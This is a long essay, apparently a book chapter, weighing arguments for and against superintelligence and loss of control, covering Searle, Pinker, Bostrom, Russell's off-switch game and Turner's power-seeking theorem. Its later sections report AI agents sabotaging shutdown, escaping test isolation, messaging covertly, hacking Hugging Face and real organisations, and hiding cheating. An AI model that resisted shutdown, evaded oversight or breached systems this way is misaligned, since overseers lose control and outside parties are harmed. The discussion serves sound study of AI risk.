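Floridi says that improving machines with the intelligence of an abacus only adds zeros to zero, because he thinks they lack understanding, along with mental states, intentions, consciousness and "flexible intelligence". An abacus is a fair example of something that lacks all of these. Its beads have only the meaning that the person moving them supplies.

The same reasoning would imply that a human brain understands nothing, since none of its 86 billion neurons understands anything. People do understand things, so understanding can apparently arise from parts that have none. Floridi says nobody seems able to explain how a conscious, intelligent being might emerge from a Turing machine. That is true, but nobody can fully explain how one emerges from neurons either, and it does. He needs a reason why neurons can produce such a being and circuits can't. The best-known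 candidate is Searle's. Floridi counts Searle among the AItheists, whose faith he calls misplaced, but he has also said that he agrees with much of Searle's view.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle used the Chinese room to argue that rearranging symbols does not give them meaning, so running a program can never be enough for thought. Critics answered that the person in the room is only one component, and that the whole system, rulebook included, might understand Chinese. Searle replied that the person could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. His critics doubt that intuitions about such an impossible feat of memory are reliable, and philosophers still disagree about the argument.

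Whoever is right, Searle's argument sets no limit on what a machine can do, because he stipulated that the answers leaving the room are as good as a native speaker's. Suppose someone passes in a question about how to build a faster computer. If the rulebook covers engineering as well as it covers small talk, the design that comes out will work whether or not anything in the room understood it. Searle was attacking strong AI, which *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* defines as the idea that machines will one day think and understand because they run a program. He had no objection to weak AI, which aims only to simulate intelligent behaviour.

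In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers have limits because people handle ordinary situations through bodily skill and a sense of what matters, which nobody could write down as rules for a computer. He also described the "first step fallacy", the source of Floridi's remark about the tree and the moon. The warning was justified, because AI researchers had announced breakthroughs that led nowhere.

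Dreyfus was mostly attacking programs built from explicit rules, and he was largely right about them. But a language model learns from examples instead of following rules that people wrote. In the 1992 edition he also considered learning networks, and doubted that networks without human bodies and needs would generalise as people do. They may well generalise differently, but they can now do a great deal without bodies. Floridi himself complains that what computers cannot do is "a conveniently movable target", and the complaint applies to Dreyfus much more than to Searle.

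### Understanding and competence

People use "intelligence" in at least two senses: understanding, which means grasping what the symbols are about, and competence, which means getting good results across many tasks. Floridi notices the ambiguity and says that if doing more things better by processing more data counts as thinking, then "we are having a linguistic debate". He is right, and people who believe in superintelligence can concede the word to him.

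I. J. Good's prediction does not depend on intelligence being a single thing that a machine could have more of. He defined an ultraintelligent machine by what it does, and his feedback loop needs only a machine that produces better designs than human engineers do. His argument stays the same if "competence" replaces "intelligence" throughout. Floridi expects machines to take on more and more tasks, including some "beyond our abilities", and he gives no reason to think that designing AI systems will be an exception. Good's prediction could therefore come true even if Floridi is right that machines understand nothing.

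The most striking example of competence without understanding so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had been working on it with Claude, released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later the maintainers of Lean and its library of theorems, Mathlib, certified the proof in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and ran the proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages.

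unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT also checked it, and found that the main theorems rely on nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. These theorems include a generalised hypothesis for one important family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, though not the still broader conjectures. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not decided in December whether to pay, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

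Claude worked on the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with Alpöge, who chose the approach, building on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, the 1969 proof used a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end and that he was not yet expert in Claude's parts of the argument.

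James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. If Floridi is right, Claude doesn't understand the proof any better than the mathematicians do, even though the proof is correct.

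Some mathematicians and philosophers think this disqualifies it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people must be able to share a proof and learn from it. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week, compares the achievement to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest "in the name of mountaineering". These critics may well be right about what mathematics is for, but the machine still reached the result, and anyone who worries about what machines can do has to take that into account.

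### How far competence can go without understanding

Floridi could give a better reply than the one about the abacus. Understanding helps people cope with unfamiliar situations. A system that succeeds without understanding might perform superbly until something changes, then fail in ways no person would. It might also stop improving at some point, even with more training.

In a 2022 essay published in Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Pinker notes that GPT-3 learned from half a trillion words, which he puts at about 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children get pretty good at language in three years. He took this, together with GPT-3's blunders, as a sign that it lacked a model of the world and was compensating with vast amounts of text.

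The game of Go provides a clearer example. In February 2023 the Financial Times reported that Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, had beaten a top Go program in 14 games out of 15. He slowly surrounded one of its groups of stones with a large loop while playing decoy moves elsewhere on the board. Another computer program had found this weakness, but a person could learn to exploit it, and a decent human opponent would have noticed the loop forming. The Go program had surpassed every professional by playing vast numbers of games against itself, yet it had not securely learned what it means for a group to be surrounded.

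This is good evidence that a machine can be far better than people on average and still have gaps in its competence that no expert would have. That is a reason not to put such a machine in charge of a hospital, but it is less reassuring about danger, because a powerful system is dangerous if it fails unpredictably. People can also work around the gaps by pairing a brittle system with a reliable checker, which lets the two achieve things that neither could alone. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that a machine's proofs can be trusted because, although a model may propose thousands of flawed arguments, the proof checker Lean accepts only arguments in which every step follows.

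The reply also changes what Floridi has to defend. If understanding affects performance in unfamiliar situations, researchers can test for it, and machines might pass. If it doesn't affect performance, machines could do everything Good predicted without ever having it. Floridi claimed in October 2026 that language models solve problems without being intelligent, whatever they go on to achieve, which commits him to something close to the second view.

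### Squirrels, snakes and cruise ships

Floridi also doubts that people will go on thinking of intelligence as a single phenomenon. This is hard to square with his abacus comparison, since zero intelligence is still a point on a scale. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, takes the idea much further. He complains that technical people, Bostrom included, draw intelligence as a line from a small animal at one end to a genius at the other, as if it were loudness in decibels. That picture makes it easy to imagine increasing intelligence.

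Kelly, a co-founder of Wired magazine, thinks that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. He also denies that humans have general-purpose minds. Mind Matters' *Superintelligent AI Is Still a Myth* (2020) repeats his best example, which is that squirrels can remember where they buried hundreds of nuts and so would easily beat a Nobel laureate in a contest to find them. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell denies in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that progress on narrow tasks moves along a continuum towards general intelligence. She also stresses that the things people find easiest are often the hardest for machines.

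Kelly is right that there are many abilities, but his conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose you give every mind a score for each ability. Mind x is then clearly ahead of mind y if

xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every ability i, and xᵢ > yᵢ for at least one.

By this rule, neither the squirrel nor the laureate is ahead of the other. But a laureate with a squirrel's memory for nuts is ahead of the same laureate without it, and we can say so without adding up their scores. Good's definition doesn't need a total either, because it requires a machine to far surpass people in all their intellectual activities, however many there are. An early reply, Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, also found Kelly unconvincing.

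*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, parodies this kind of argument by purporting to show that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Alexander retells the joke in his letter to Pinker. The mock argument is that size has many dimensions, so it would be naive to call any machine "bigger" than a person. Some people are tall and thin and others are short and fat, a snake can be dozens of feet long and only a few inches high, and a bubble has a large surface around almost nothing. But words like "big" and "smart" can be vague in close cases and still be clear in extreme ones, such as when a cruise ship is compared with a person.

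The parody refutes the claim that nothing could be smarter than a human. It can't show that AI will exceed humans in every ability, as a cruise ship exceeds them in every dimension, rather than only in some, as a snake can be longer than a person but thinner. That depends on how abilities go together in practice.

### Whether abilities rise together

Pinker accepts that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call the common factor g. But in a 2022 exchange he compared g to horsepower, a meaningful number that doesn't explain how a car moves. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. By that definition, a basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win would be stupid for a team trying to lose, and a strategy that works under professional rules may fail under college ones.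 He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that the future holds "just better and better gadgets".

Alexander replies that a common factor appears well beyond humans. Researchers have found something like g in rats and primates, and comparisons between species confirm that chimpanzees are smarter than mice. Among AI systems, the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in these skills. He cites a 2024 paper on language models by Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, and says a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in a model's scores on any benchmark. The 80% is actually a share of the variation across a set of benchmarks, so the factor could explain much less of the variation on a particular one. The figure still counts against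 Pinker's picture of intelligence as separate gadgets.

But a common factor describes only how the models differ from one another, not how they compare with people. For example, models could double their scores on two tasks with each generation, where a human expert scores 100 on both.

| Generation | Proving theorems | Running a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 80 | 8 |
| 5 | 160 | 16 |
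| 7 | 640 | 64 |
| 8 | 1,280 | 128 |

The two scores always move together, so one factor explains all of the variation. Yet for three generations the models are superhuman at theorems and worse than people at running hospitals. Alexander accepts that AI is now in such a period. He expects it to end when further improvement brings the weaker skills above human level too, as happens here in generation 8. By then the machine is nearly thirteen times as good as the expert at theorems. If real progress looked like this, a machine that matched people at everything would already be far better than them at most things.

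The figures in the second column could also stall, because nobody can assess how well a hospital is managed as quickly as a computer can check a proof. A common factor in past scores is weak evidence that the figures in both columns will keep doubling, especially if most of the benchmarks test tasks that are easy to mark.

The AI models of late 2026 are very uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out three days before the Riemann proof, still makes mistakes with spreadsheets and falls short of what Epoch AI expects of an employee. The proof came from Claude, another company's model, so this contrast is between two systems rather than within one. Still, a person who could prove the Riemann hypothesis could almost certainly learn to handle a spreadsheet, and the same inference is unsafe for AI systems. What humans find most difficult is a poor guide to what remains difficult for machines. Yates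 (2026) may still be right, in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, to think that people will look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours".

Kelly therefore seems right that there will probably be no single day on which machines become smarter than people. But this reduces the danger less than he supposes. A machine that could break into computer networks better than anyone alive would be a serious threat even if it were hopeless with spreadsheets.

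### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Pinker complains that believers never define superintelligence. Aaronson admits that he has no principled definition, but he offers an example he thinks almost anyone would accept, a program that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If thinking is a kind of computation, the program could in principle simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Thousands of copies of Einstein and other geniuses, working together, would soon be the leading intellectual force on Earth. Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to build AI this way, but he argues that if such a thing is possible, whether people can achieve it is an engineering question.

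Pinker answers that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein was wrong in some arguments about quantum physics, and in the early 1950s he thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. A program that made such pronouncements in seconds would hardly be a superintelligence. Pinker's point is partly fair, since a genius in one field can be foolish in another. But a mind could surpass everyone else in physics without being wise about everything.

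Pinker's more technical objection is that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra yes-or-no choice in a theory doubles the number of candidates, a searcher who works a thousand times faster can handle theories with only about ten more choices in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. He concludes that scientific progress depends on searching the right tiny fraction of possible theories, which takes quality as well as speed.

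Aaronson calls this a "switcheroo". The thought experiment starts with a simulated Einstein who already has the real one's talent for finding shortcuts, and then speeds him up. Aaronson seems to have the better argument, because Einstein did not find relativity by working through a list of theories. Pinker's calculation applies to a fast machine without good judgement about where to look, which might describe some AI systems but not a copy of Einstein.

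### What thinking alone cannot find out

Pinker's other objection to the fast Einstein is harder to answer. Scientists learn about the world from particle accelerators, space probes, wet labs and clinical trials, and thinking faster would not make these run faster. "Speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold," he writes. Aaronson had already conceded part of this. His Einstein could propose experiments to human physicists but would wait a very long subjective time for the answers. At a thousand times normal speed, a month-long experiment would seem to him to take 83 years.

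Kelly likewise holds that intelligence is only one factor in progress. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed some of the best physicists in the world but spent most of its money on industry. According to *Atomic Audit* (1998), edited by Stephen Schwartz, the project cost about $1.9 billion to the end of 1945. More than four-fifths of that paid for the sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bombs, received about 4%. Cleverer physicists could have saved some of this money by finding a cheaper way to separate uranium, but they would still have needed industrial plants to do it.

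How much this slows a machine down depends on how it finds out whether it is right. Mathematics is at one extreme, because checking a proof doesn't require waiting for cells to grow. Certifying the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof took about a day. The field moved very fast in 2026. De Toffoli and Duede list the refutation in May of a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years, OpenAI's proof in September about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, and hundreds of further solutions in October.

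Some of these results are more secure than others. OpenAI's September proof covers the version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Mathematicians think it appears correct but have not fully vetted it, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper on the version without an outside force, but Hindustan Times notes that they had not yet released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends. The Riemann proof has much stronger support, because anyone can rerun the checks. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* concedes that having one computer check another's work sounds circular, but points out that Lean's checker is a small program that follows rules literally,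 unlike a language model, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others.

Medicine is close to the other extreme. Suppose a new drug takes 12 years to develop, with 3 years spent finding the molecule and 9 testing it in animals and people. A machine that found the molecule instantly would only cut the total from 12 years to 9. Greater intelligence would not make a side effect that takes two years of treatment to develop appear any sooner. The same applies in varying degrees to particle physics, new materials, agriculture and most kinds of manufacturing.

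A better scientist needs fewer experiments, however, and Pinker grants that strokes of genius can speed up discovery. For example, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, relied on earlier experiments but spared biologists an enormous number of new ones. It learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, and then predicted some 200 million more. Biologists still had to find out what the proteins do in a living body and which drugs are safe.

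Many of the abilities that worry people most are closer to mathematics than to medicine, because they can be tested quickly. Someone looking for a flaw in a program can usually run a copy and test thousands of attacks in an afternoon. Persuasion needs real people, but each conversation takes minutes and a machine can hold millions of them at once. Pinker's objection is therefore strong against the idea that superintelligence would cure all diseases within months, but it gives much less reason to dismiss the danger of a machine that hacks, deceives or designs other software.

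A machine also doesn't have to own a factory to use one. The American government, not the physicists at Los Alamos, built Oak Ridge and Hanford, because a few scientists had convinced it that a bomb was possible. The work took more than 100,000 people, most of whom had no idea what they were making.

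## Whether a machine without desires could escape control

A machine that could talk a government into building factories would still need a reason to do it. Steven Pinker and Jerry Kaplan think it would have none, and so does Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and Meta's former chief AI scientist. They think people evolved the desire to dominate one another, and computers have no such evolutionary history.

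### Horns and orangutans

Pinker set out the objection in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), arguing that intelligence helps a mind reach its goals but does not supply them. In his view, humans combine reasoning with ambition because natural selection favoured ancestors who fought for status and resources, but reasoning does not require ambition. In his 2022 debate with Aaronson, he ridiculed the idea that a clever tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination".

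LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". LeCun likes to cite orangutans, which are nearly as clever as we are but live mostly alone and show little interest in ruling each other.

Kaplan warned Mounk that he would interrupt whenever the conversation gave machines intentions they don't have. He accepts that AI products can do a lot of damage, but compares this to a child choking on a toy, which the manufacturer failed to foresee and the toy did not plan.

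In remarks reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker called the whole discussion "unmoored from evolutionary biology" and from several other fields, and complained that its participants pile one dubious assumption on another. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, still calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous". His first example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible and uses human bodies as raw material. According to IT之家, he thinks such stories confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate.

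This is a convincing answer to *Terminator*. But training a model is rather like selection, because developers repeatedly adjust it in whatever direction raises its score. There is no reason for this to produce jealousy or a desire for status, but it does favour whatever raises the score, including cheating that the scorer fails to catch. Models also learn from human writing, which is full of ambition and deceit, and Mounk mentions the worry that they pick up ideas from science fiction about machines taking over. A model that can write a convincing villain has learned how villains behave, though it may not behave that way itself.

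### Goals without desires

Most people who fear losing control of AI use "goal" to mean an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards, and they do not expect the system to feel ambition. A chess program, for example, has no feelings about its queen but protects it because losing it makes winning less likely. Floridi should find this sense of "goal" easy to accept, since he holds that machines can act successfully without understanding anything.

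Bostrom stated two theses about such goals in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Pinker's remark that goals come from outside intelligence is almost the same claim. Pinker infers that a clever machine need not want power, and Bostrom infers that it need not care about people. Both inferences are sound, because the thesis is only about what is possible, not how likely any particular goal is.

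Pinker and Bostrom disagree about instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that even a chess-playing robot would break into other machines, copy itself and resist being switched off unless its designers took special precautions. Bostrom lists five common intermediate goals: staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. The argument requires only that a machine plans, not that it has an alpha male's desire to dominate. Alignment Forum readers who discussed Pinker's debate with Aaronson were dismayed that Pinker, whose books they loved, seemed not to know this argument.

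### Fetching the coffee

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell sums up instrumental convergence with the slogan that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Suppose a robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 1% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.99 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch. A robot that only maximises this score will therefore disable the switch, even though it has no fear of death or hostility towards the people nearby.

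Russell used an example of this kind against LeCun in a public exchange on Facebook in 2019. LeCun answered that the robot's reason to resist disappears as soon as the coffee arrives, and that only a remarkably stupid designer would build a powerful machine without adding safeguards to its objective. The arithmetic partly supports him, since a penalty of 0.02 for touching the switch would change the robot's choice. But the designer has to think of everything else the robot might do instead, such as locking the door or sending the person on an errand, and a cleverer robot has more such options. LeCun's point about the coffee is also less reassuring for agents that companies build to work for days on open-ended tasks.

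Russell would rather make the machine uncertain about what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues analysed this approach in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a robot has a plan that, as far as it knows, has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 4, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the owner knows whether the plan is good and will stop it only if it is bad, waiting for the owner's decision has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the robot does best by letting the owner decide whether to switch it off.

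This result depends on the robot's doubt about its plan. A robot that is certain its plan is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting, and loses something if the owner might stop it by mistake. Even a doubtful robot will go ahead without waiting if it expects the owner to judge wrongly more than 30% of the time. So a machine that pursues goals need not resist its operators, which is an important qualification to Omohundro's claim. But nobody has yet shown how to reliably train a large language model to have this uncertainty.

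### A theorem about keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved a version of instrumental convergence in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They study an agent that moves between a finite number of states, knows exactly what each action leads to, and always acts to collect the most reward. They ask what such an agent does across many different reward functions when nobody has told it to seek power.

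In a simple case, the agent can let people shut it down, which leads to a single end state, or stay on, which lets it reach any one of n others. Take any list of different rewards and deal them out to the n + 1 end states in every possible order. Shutdown gets the highest reward in exactly 1 out of n + 1 of these deals, and in all the others the agent does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues define the agent's power, roughly, as the reward it could expect to get from its position, averaged over reward functions. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the figures are:

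| End states within reach if it stays on | Chance that shutdown is best | Average reward from staying on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 99 | 1% | 0.99 |

The paper extends this to a wide class of environments. If one choice leaves the agent a copy of every option the other choice would leave it, plus more, then the first choice is at least as good for most reward functions. The paper's example is the video game Pac-Man, where being eaten by a ghost leads only to the end of the game, so a player with almost any aim should avoid the ghosts.

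The proof is sound, but it assumes an agent that acts optimally and knows exactly what its actions will do, and real AI systems do neither. It also defines "power" as having options, which an agent can keep without taking anything from anyone. Turner himself later argued, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), that training with rewards strengthens whatever habits earned reward in the past and doesn't usually create a system that aims at reward. If he is right, a theorem about perfect maximisers is of little use for predicting what a trained model will do.

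Developers don't choose goals at random, either. Only 1% of goals in the last row of the table favour shutdown, but "do the task, and stop when somebody tells you to" is an obvious goal to choose. The theorem is most relevant when developers try to give a machine that goal and fail.

### Gallow's smaller list

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test Bostrom's list. He gives an ideally rational agent random desires and asks whether its choices tend to favor some options over others. In a single decision, they don't favor any item on the list. If you know nothing about what an agent wants, you have no reason to think it prefers staying alive to any other option.

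He does find three tendencies. The agent prefers options that leave it more choices later, much as in Turner's theorem. It also prefers to keep its present desires, since a future self with other desires would work for something else. And it tends to leave less to chance, though this effect can be small. Suppose it has three options, two with certain outcomes and one a coin toss between two outcomes. If the agent's values are random, the coin toss is its best option 29% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if it had no such tendency.

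Gallow finds no general bias towards self-improvement or acquiring resources. He concludes that instrumental rationality gives at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome. This seems right about agents whose desires are completely random. But people will build machines to do things in the physical world or in the economy, and more money, computing power and time help with most such jobs. Bostrom's case therefore depends on ordinary facts about the world, and less on the nature of rationality than he suggested. It also becomes less certain, because those facts include ways to stop a machine, such as police, passwords and people who can switch it off.

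### One goal at any cost

Another of Pinker's objections to the paperclip maximiser is that any intelligent listener would know that an engineer who asks for more paperclips doesn't want people turned into them. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker wrote that balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence, not extras that engineers might forget to install. On this view, a system that pursued one goal regardless of the consequences would be stupid, and so unable to defeat us.

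He was right about understanding. Language models work out what people mean fairly well, and the old fear of a machine that takes every order literally now seems dated. But a machine can know what you want without acting on it, just as a con man can understand his victim's wishes. People know that sex evolved because it leads to children, yet they use contraception, because natural selection gave them a desire for sex rather than a desire to fulfil its evolutionary function. In the same way, training may give a model aims that differ a little from those its developers intended, and the model could describe the difference accurately and still act on the aims it has.

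Having many goals doesn't remove the problem either, because a machine can't achieve any of them while it is off. It would help if one of its goals were to keep people in charge, and if that goal took priority when it conflicted with the others. Pinker could call any machine without that priority stupid, but it could still be excellent at breaking into computers.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) make a related objection more carefully in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*. They think the usual argument for extinction depends on two different ideas of intelligence. The claim that machines will outgrow our control assumes that they have general intelligence, meaning they can do everything people can and more. That includes asking whether their goals are worth having. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which takes a goal as given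 and looks for ways to reach it. On their account, a machine that couldn't question a goal such as making paperclips would lack the general intelligence that was supposed to let it escape our control.

The objection shows that people use the word loosely. But questioning a goal doesn't mean giving it up. A mother who learns that evolution made her love her children doesn't stop loving them. A machine that examines its goals has to judge them by some standard, which may be those same goals. Müller and Cannon would need to show that good enough reasoning leads any mind towards decent values, which philosophers have disagreed about for centuries.

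Bostrom's followers can also base the whole argument on instrumental intelligence, by supposing a machine that plans, hacks and persuades better than people without reflecting on why it does so. Müller and Cannon grant that such a system could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, and deny only that it would be a superintelligence.

Pinker's remaining reassurance was that people wouldn't be foolish enough to create the danger. In *Enlightenment Now*, he advised against building a doomsday computer. *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that somebody could build one inadvertently. In 2018 Pinker also found it absurd that engineers brilliant enough to create such a machine would give it power without testing it. But by 2026, IT之家 reports, he admitted that he hadn't expected AI companies to release products so recklessly,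 and he found it ironic that many of those driving the race had warned of the danger. He now recommends careful safety engineering with independent oversight and human control, which is close to what many of the people he criticises ask for.

### What happened in July 2026

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran an experiment much like Russell's coffee example. Models worked through simple maths problems after a warning that the computer would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs even when instructed to allow it, and far more often without that instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared if the instructions made clear that shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. The models apparently resisted because they put the task first when nobody had clearly told them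 otherwise, not because they valued survival.

A much more serious incident, unrelated to shutdown, occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It ran about 1,200 agents, copies of a model that can use software tools on their own, and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. They got out, found a way to communicate, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The journalist Mathew Ingram cites METR's count of more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board and about 700 agents in the attack. Singal, in *How To Navigate the Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, adds that the agents also hacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. OpenAI dates the attack to 11–13 July, but Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language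 of AI*, says attacks ran from May to late July.

METR's independent investigation in August found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answer keys. This differs slightly from Mounk's account, in which the agents wanted the answers. Nothing in the finding suggests that they wished to survive or gain power. It does fit the pattern of the coffee robot, in which a system with a narrow task takes a drastic step because it looks useful for that task.

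Anthropic had similar cases. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. One model's malicious software ended up running on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. The company had set up the tests wrongly, so the models may have been doing roughly what it had asked, but to real targets instead of practice ones. If so, these incidents are weaker evidence of unauthorised goals than the OpenAI case.

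OpenAI had more trouble even after tightening its controls. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past limits on its internet access, and OpenAI paused much of its work with its most capable models. At the end of the month Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### Rogue agents or careless people

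Kaplan calls the Hugging Face case "a total failure of the test environment". He told Mounk that it brought to mind incompetence and negligence. OpenAI had deliberately turned off its models' safety controls. Kaplan considers this reasonable in a test, but compares it to cutting a car's brake line to see what happens. He also dislikes talk of a thousand conspirators, since OpenAI was running many copies of one program so that each could work on a different problem. According to Kaplan, the controls on the public versions were strong enough that OpenAI's software refused to help Hugging Face investigate the attack.

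Many commentators agree with him. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, see "a gross failure of security governance" and no sign of an emerging superintelligence. They think people mistake a security problem for an awakening because the machines talk like us. The columnist Michael Hiltzik argues in the L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) that the systems remain under the control of human handlers, who failed to pay attention. He quotes Melanie Mitchell, who blames the people "who failed at engineering safe testing conditions".

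Part of this dispute is about language. According to Olson, a widely read essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as a civilisation and a conspiracy. Olson thinks this distracts from OpenAI's human failures. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes the same complaint in Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, and adds that such words could lead people to believe that the systems are conscious and deserve legal rights. Patel defended his choice of words. But some of the most humanlike phrases came from the agents themselves. Ingram notes that "Covert mailbox among agents!" was an actual message. It suggests that the agents' processing represented the channel as hidden, though it isn't evidence of excitement.

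Kaplan and Hiltzik are right that OpenAI is responsible, because a company that runs software able to break into other firms must contain it, and OpenAI failed to. But bad security explains only how the agents could attack Hugging Face, not why they did. A car without brakes rolls downhill, but it doesn't search for a way out of the garage. Kaplan's point about the single program is also a reason for concern, because copies of one program are likely to share the same faults and may work together more easily. Hiltzik's claim that the handlers were still in control is hard to reconcile with the fact that they learned of the attack from the victim.

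Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* takes a middle position that fits the evidence better. Its two writers are sceptical about technological apocalypse and say they have no expertise in AI. They see little sign that the agents acted "of their own volition", but they note that the agents violated instructions, broke into outside databases and covered up cheating. They also note that software doesn't need to be autonomous to do terrible damage.

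We can't tell from this whether the agents reasoned their way to the attack from a goal, as Omohundro and Bostrom would expect, or followed habits that training had rewarded, as Turner's later work suggests. Developers might train away bad habits once they notice them. An agent that works out why breaking a rule would be useful is harder to correct, because it can do the same with the next rule. Either way, the events of summer 2026 refuted the claim that a machine without desires will stay contained. However, the agents were being tested with their safety controls off, and people did stop them.

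### From lost control to extinction

Losing control of a few hundred agents for some days is very far from the end of humanity, and Pinker (2026) begins *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with that gap. He quotes the darker ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Scott Alexander helped to write, in which a superintelligent AI pretends to be on our side and covers the land with factories. In 2030 it finds people too much of an impediment, kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and hunts down the survivors with drones. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction through AI between one in five and one in three.

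Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, examined this last step in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They asked whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases, or deliberate changes to the climate. People are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet, so killing all of them would be extraordinarily hard. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive.

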